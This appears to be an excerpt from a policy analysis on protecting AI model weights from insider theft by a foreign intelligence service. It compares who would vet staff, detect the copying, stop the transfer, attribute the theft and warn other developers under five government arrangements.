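| Require more of developers | The developer, to a legal standard | The developer, from its logs | The developer | The FBI, once the developer calls | The developer, through a compulsory report |
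| Help above a line | The government, for staff who can reach the weights | The developer inside, intelligence agencies abroad | The developer | The FBI and intelligence agencies, using the developer's logs | A named agency |
| State custody | The government, through a security clearance | Government counterintelligence | The site's operators, under government orders | The government | The government, if a second developer still exists |
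| No training without protection | The developer, with checks by the regulator | The developer, after government tests | The developer, unless the regulator had refused the licence | The FBI, while the regulator looks for a breach of the licence | The regulator |
| Deter and limit damage | The developer, through ordinary checks | The developer if it can, otherwise agencies that later see somebody using the model | The developer, if it notices | Intelligence agencies, as a top priority | The government, which also warns likely victims |

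A check at hiring fails under every arrangement because nobody had recruited the engineer yet, so somebody has to repeat it. A government that gives him a clearance can make him report his foreign contacts and travel, and can compare his answers with its own records. An employer can ask the same questions but has fewer ways to find out that he lied. He might also have reported the threat to his parents if he had known of anyone who could help them. IFP's plan for employees to report threats to government agencies addresses this problem.

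The intercepted message can't help the developer unless the agency passes it on, and a law that only demands more of companies would not require the agency to do so. Under an arrangement with a named agency, a cleared person at the company could hear of the message that afternoon and look for unusual copying by anyone with access to the weights. The agency might still hesitate, because it may want to keep watching the officer to learn whom else he has recruited, and a search inside the company could alert him. A government that relied on deterrence would be most tempted to wait, because it needs proof of who was behind the theft. A written agreement could establish in advance that stopping the loss of weights takes priority over collecting evidence.

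Stopping the transfer is the least disputed task. Whoever runs the data centre can cut the connection and has about 28 hours to do it. If the government took custody of the weights, that person would work for the government but have the same deadline. If the regulator had refused to license the model, the engineer would not have had its weights to send, although he could still have given away research secrets.

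Attribution begins with the developer's logs, which identify the account that copied the file and trace the file as far as a server in Ohio. The FBI can get a court order for the server's records, but only an intelligence agency is likely to connect them to the consultant and his government. How quickly attribution is needed depends on its purpose. A prosecutor can take months to build a case against the engineer, while officials who want to warn the model's likely victims need a rough answer within days.

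The second developer would need the officer's alias, his cover company and the way he approaches people, so that it could ask its staff whether they had met him. A general warning that spies are interested in AI would not be enough. The first developer could supply some of these details if the engineer confessed, but it may not want to tell a competitor that it has lost its best model. An agency has no such commercial motive, but it has sources to protect and may be least willing to share the alias.
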